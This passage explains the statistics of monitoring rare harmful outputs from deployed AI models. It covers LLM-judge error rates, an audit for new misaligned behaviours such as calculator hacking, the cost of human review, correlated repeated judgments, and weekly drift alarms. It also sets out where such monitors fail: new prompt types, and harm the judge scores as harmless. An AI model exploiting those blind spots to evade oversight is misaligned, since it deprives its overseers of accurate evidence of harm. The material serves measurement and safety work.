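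An upper limit is easier to obtain than an estimate, because false flags can only raise the flagged rate. Even if the evaluator knows nothing about specificity,

p ≤ f / Se

In the example, this gives a limit of 12.1 per 10,000. The limit is loose but valid, apart from sampling error in f, as long as the evaluator doesn't overestimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 90 of 100 known harmful outputs, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is about 84%, which raises the limit on p to 13 per 10,000. The known examples must also resemble the harmful outputs that occur in deployment, because testing the judge on old examples won't reveal that it misses a new kind of harm entirely.

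Williams and colleagues computed a limit that depends on a similar assumption. They audited about 700,000 sampled outputs for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed that at most ten such kinds existed and that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind expected to appear 20 times has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the total chance of error for ten kinds is at most 5%. This gives a limit of 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000, for each kind. The evidence that the audit can find such behaviours comes from one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

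### Human review and repeated judgments

Reviewers can remove false flags with little work by reading the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read about 1,090 outputs per million and confirm 90 as harmful. The ten missed outputs are harder to find because they are among almost a million unflagged ones. To show that no more than one in 100,000 unflagged outputs is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 at random and find no harmful ones. If they read 3,000 and found none, they could show only that the rate of harm among unflagged outputs is at most 0.1%, which is ten times the true overall rate.

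Reviewers also disagree with one another. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time, so many sensitive conversations have no undisputed label to check the judge against.

Running the judge twice and requiring both runs to flag an output would remove nearly all false flags only if the judge's errors were independent. In that case, false flags would fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and about 99% of the remaining flags would be real. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings. With correlations that high, only 9–15% of double flags would be real.

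The same paper tested a common statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings alone, assuming independent errors. The model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Allowing for correlated errors raised coverage to 90% on one set of test items, half of which were actual positives. The paper did not test the method with positives as rare as about one in 10,000, a setting in which even a tiny error in the estimated false-positive rate would matter.

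### Alarms for changes between weeks

A company can also compare the severity scores from one week with those from the next. Suppose it scores a million outputs each week and uses the two-sample Anderson–Darling test. If all the new failures score above everything else, about 630 of them would raise the expected statistic to its critical value. A hundred would raise it by only about 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, shifting all of them by 0.25% of a standard deviation would have the same effect as 630 new failures.

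The test would catch a broad change in tone or a large outbreak of severe outputs, but it would also react to harmless changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose during 2025 in conversations users submitted as feedback, but couldn't tell whether the model, the users or their trust in AI had changed. Users also send many related messages, so the company has to correct for the design effect or resample whole users.

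Counting flags above a fixed threshold is more sensitive to rare harm, but the judge's errors still limit it. If the harmful-output rate in the earlier example doubles from 100 to 200 per million, the expected number of flags rises from 1,090 to 1,180. A two-sided test at the 5% level, comparing two weeks of a million outputs each, would detect this increase a little under half the time. A fall in the judge's specificity from 99.90% to 99.89% would produce almost the same increase, about 100 flags.

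Weekly tests at the 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. The betting test by Richter and colleagues avoids this accumulation, and because it gives both models the same prompts, a change in traffic can't trigger it. But it would miss a failure that occurs only on a new type of prompt. Prompts can change suddenly, as they did for Grok. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before its owner, Elon Musk, shared an altered picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

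The absence of an alarm doesn't bound the harmful-output rate, because the test detects only changes and a model can fail equally often every week. The test also misses an increase in harmful outputs that the judge scores as harmless.
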